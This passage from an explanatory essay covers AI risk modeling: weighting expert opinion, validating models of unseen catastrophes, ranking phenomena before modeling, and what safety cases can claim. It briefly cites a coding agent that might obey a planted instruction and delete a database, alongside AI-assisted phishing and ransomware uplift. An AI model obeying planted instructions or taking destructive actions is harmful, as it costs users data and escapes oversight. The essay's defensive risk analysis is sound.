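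Analysts can combine expert opinion with test data by treating the opinion as imaginary observations. If the experts' 30% estimate counts as ten observations, and testers then find 4 expert messages in 40, the new estimate is (3 + 4)/(10 + 40), or 14%. If the opinion counts as 100 observations, the new estimate is 24%. The estimate depends heavily on the weight given to the opinion, and Jackson and colleagues leave open exactly how to combine different kinds of evidence.

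They illustrate the approach with AI-assisted phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold. They also argue that society has to decide which risks are intolerable, and that better statistics can't settle the question.

### Checking a model against events that have not happened

Analysts can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the models' purpose. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. The participants considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field. They did not agree on what would count as sufficient validation, but they suggested some partial checks.

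One check is whether the most influential parameters stay the same when different experts supply the inputs. If the order changes each time, the model is a poor guide to priorities. A stable order shows that the model is consistent, but it may still be wrong.

A better check is to test part of the model with an experiment. If a model predicts that AI raises novice hackers' success at one step from 10% to 30%, researchers can give a random group of novices access to AI and compare their success rate with that of novices without it. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such studies begin, so that nobody can adjust them afterward. A correct prediction for one step would still leave the other steps and the total untested.

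The structure of the risk models is also in dispute. Workshop participants saw no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which risk. Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, but an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack has two steps that each succeed 50% of the time, the attack succeeds 25% of the time when the steps are independent, but 50% of the time when the same attempts succeed at both.

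Murray's method partly avoids this by asking for the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did. It still treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people.

The participants thought benchmarks were better at showing that a capability exists than at showing how often people would use it or with what result. Incident records often omit what the AI contributed. Experts can fill these gaps, but their judgments also depend on benchmarks and incidents.

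The participants expected the field to need several models. Two models might give different estimates of the annual damage but both show that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another, and a company could use that result to choose between the safeguards. The participants also thought that many current estimates might be lower bounds, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of the risk. A lower bound can justify adding a safeguard, but it can't show that a system is safe.

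### Ranking before modeling

A PIRT could help modelers choose their parameters. In the licensing procedure, ranking comes before the choice of system code. AI modelers have an even stronger reason to narrow the list early. Ten parameters form 45 pairs that might be related, while 40 form 780. In the ransomware study, ten parameters at five difficulty levels already required 50 estimates from each expert per round.

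Murray's method leaves out some of these estimates. If a step already succeeds at least 85% of the time without AI, the researchers don't ask how much AI would help, because even guaranteed success would multiply the risk by at most about 1.18. This is one of the few low ranks that can be justified with arithmetic. The justification covers only increases in risk, since the 85% could still fall if defenses improved.

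A panel that ranks phenomena before building a model may discard one that the model would have shown to be important. In the coding-agent exercise, panelists first ranked missing undo routes only medium, then changed their minds after a simple calculation. They could reconsider the phenomenon because it was still in the table. A model built only from the high-ranked phenomena would have left it out.

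Ranking and modeling should therefore alternate. The panel ranks the full list, and the modeler builds a small model from the phenomena ranked high or uncertain, along with a few ranked medium. The modeler then varies each parameter across its plausible range, and the panel votes again on any rank that conflicts with the result. The small model may be all that a company with one system and a decision due in six weeks ever needs, but it isn't enough for a developer that has promised to keep the risk below a stated level.

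### What a safety case may claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Jackson and colleagues, a risk model can supply part of that evidence. A ranking can too, but it supports weaker claims.

| Claim | What the ranking contributes | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested what informed experts thought mattered." | The list, the votes and the reasons | Records showing that the tests followed the ranks |
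| "These gaps are known." | Low knowledge ranks and the entries marked "not tested" or "not yet measurable" | A precaution and a review date for each gap |
| "We have found every important hazard." | Evidence of a careful search | Nothing could fully prove this for an open-ended system |
| "The risk is below a stated level." | Help in choosing what to measure | A direct measurement or a validated model |

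The first claim is about the process, so an auditor can check who the experts were, whether they had a stake in the release, and whether the team tested the high-priority items or only the easy ones. But a competent panel can be wrong, so the claim doesn't set an upper limit on the risk.

The second claim is useful because customers can act on it. For example, if a developer admits that nobody can yet measure how its agent behaves with suppliers' AI systems, a customer can forbid using the agent with them. But the word "these" limits the claim to gaps the panel noticed, and there may be others that the table doesn't list.

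Even if a developer has tested every priority and declared the gaps (the first two claims), it doesn't follow that it has kept the risk low (the fourth). In the coding-agent exercise, even 3,600 whole-system sessions without a loss would be consistent with a loss rate several times the head of engineering's tolerance.

### Nuclear methods without the probabilities

In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) think AI developers can learn from nuclear safety without waiting for a validated model. They begin with the usual definition of risk, in which analysts list every harmful event, multiply its frequency by its consequences and add up the results. They accept that this is impractical for systems built on language models, because nobody can list all the events and attackers adapt. But engineers, doctors and soldiers often protect people from events they can't list.

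The two authors describe a catalog of more than 100 strategies for doing so, including safety margins, several layers of defense, designs that fail safely, and devices that shut a system down quickly. The catalog also includes consulting experts on a phenomenon, so a ranking exercise would fit there without any claim to calculate risk.

The 48-hour delay on deletions shows the appeal of this approach. It protects the database whether the agent misread a folder name, obeyed a planted instruction or failed for a reason nobody has thought of. The company can see that the delay would help without knowing how likely any of these causes is.

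The evidence for the catalog as a whole is more limited. Gutfraind and Bier cite a study of one deployed system, in which reviewers looked for ways to reduce false statements by a language model. The reviewers judged 15% of the catalog's strategies highly promising and new to that setting, and the project had already considered or used another 31%. This shows that the catalog can produce ideas, but not that the ideas reduced harm. Gutfraind and Bier also warn that overlapping safeguards add cost and can cause new failures, as happened at Three Mile Island.

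The opposing view, raised earlier, is that nobody can bound the ways a frontier AI system may fail. An elevator designer can make the cable several times stronger than its expected load requires, but the designer of an AI agent has no comparable single quantity from which to set a safety margin. Jackson and colleagues add that an error in a language model's output may not be apparent from the output itself, and that nobody can readily inspect how the model reached a decision. On this view, a panel can rank only the failures it can imagine, so its list may omit the worst one.

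This objection is much stronger against some uses of a ranking than others. A ranking can miss causes that nobody has listed, just as a filter for known kinds of fraud can miss a new kind. The deletion delay doesn't depend on a complete list of causes. A developer can therefore use the ranking to choose tests and rely for protection on safeguards that also work against causes missing from the table.

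### The danger of false authority

A critic might still say that the table does more harm than good. The names of respected experts would lend it authority, as would the method's reputation in nuclear engineering, where codes and experiments support the ranks. Readers would remember that a behavior ranked "low" but forget that the rank came from seven people voting in an afternoon. A developer might then cite the exercise to explain why it had not tested something.

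Jackson and colleagues give some support to this worry. They criticize risk charts that use high, medium and low labels because the labels depend heavily on subjective interpretation and are too coarse to show small changes in capability. A PIRT with written definitions and published reasons is better than a chart without them, but its ranks are still coarse judgments.

Numbers can also create false authority. An estimated increase of $22.5 million a year looks more scientific than "high", even if another group would have estimated a tenth of that. Workshop participants were similarly concerned that detailed models could give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Replacing ranks with probabilities helps only if the probabilities are based on better evidence.

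The objection is convincing when someone offers the table as proof of safety, but much less so when a team uses it to plan tests. A team that runs the wrong test because of a wrong rank loses the company some working days and can correct the plan, whereas customers may lose their data if the company removes a safeguard because of a wrong "low".

The sponsor can require a note above the first row of the table explaining that "low" means "not first in line for testing" and does not mean "safe". The table should show the knowledge rank beside every importance rank, so that nobody can quote a low importance rank without showing how little evidence supports it. No one should remove a safeguard because of a low rank until a direct test on the current version has confirmed that rank.
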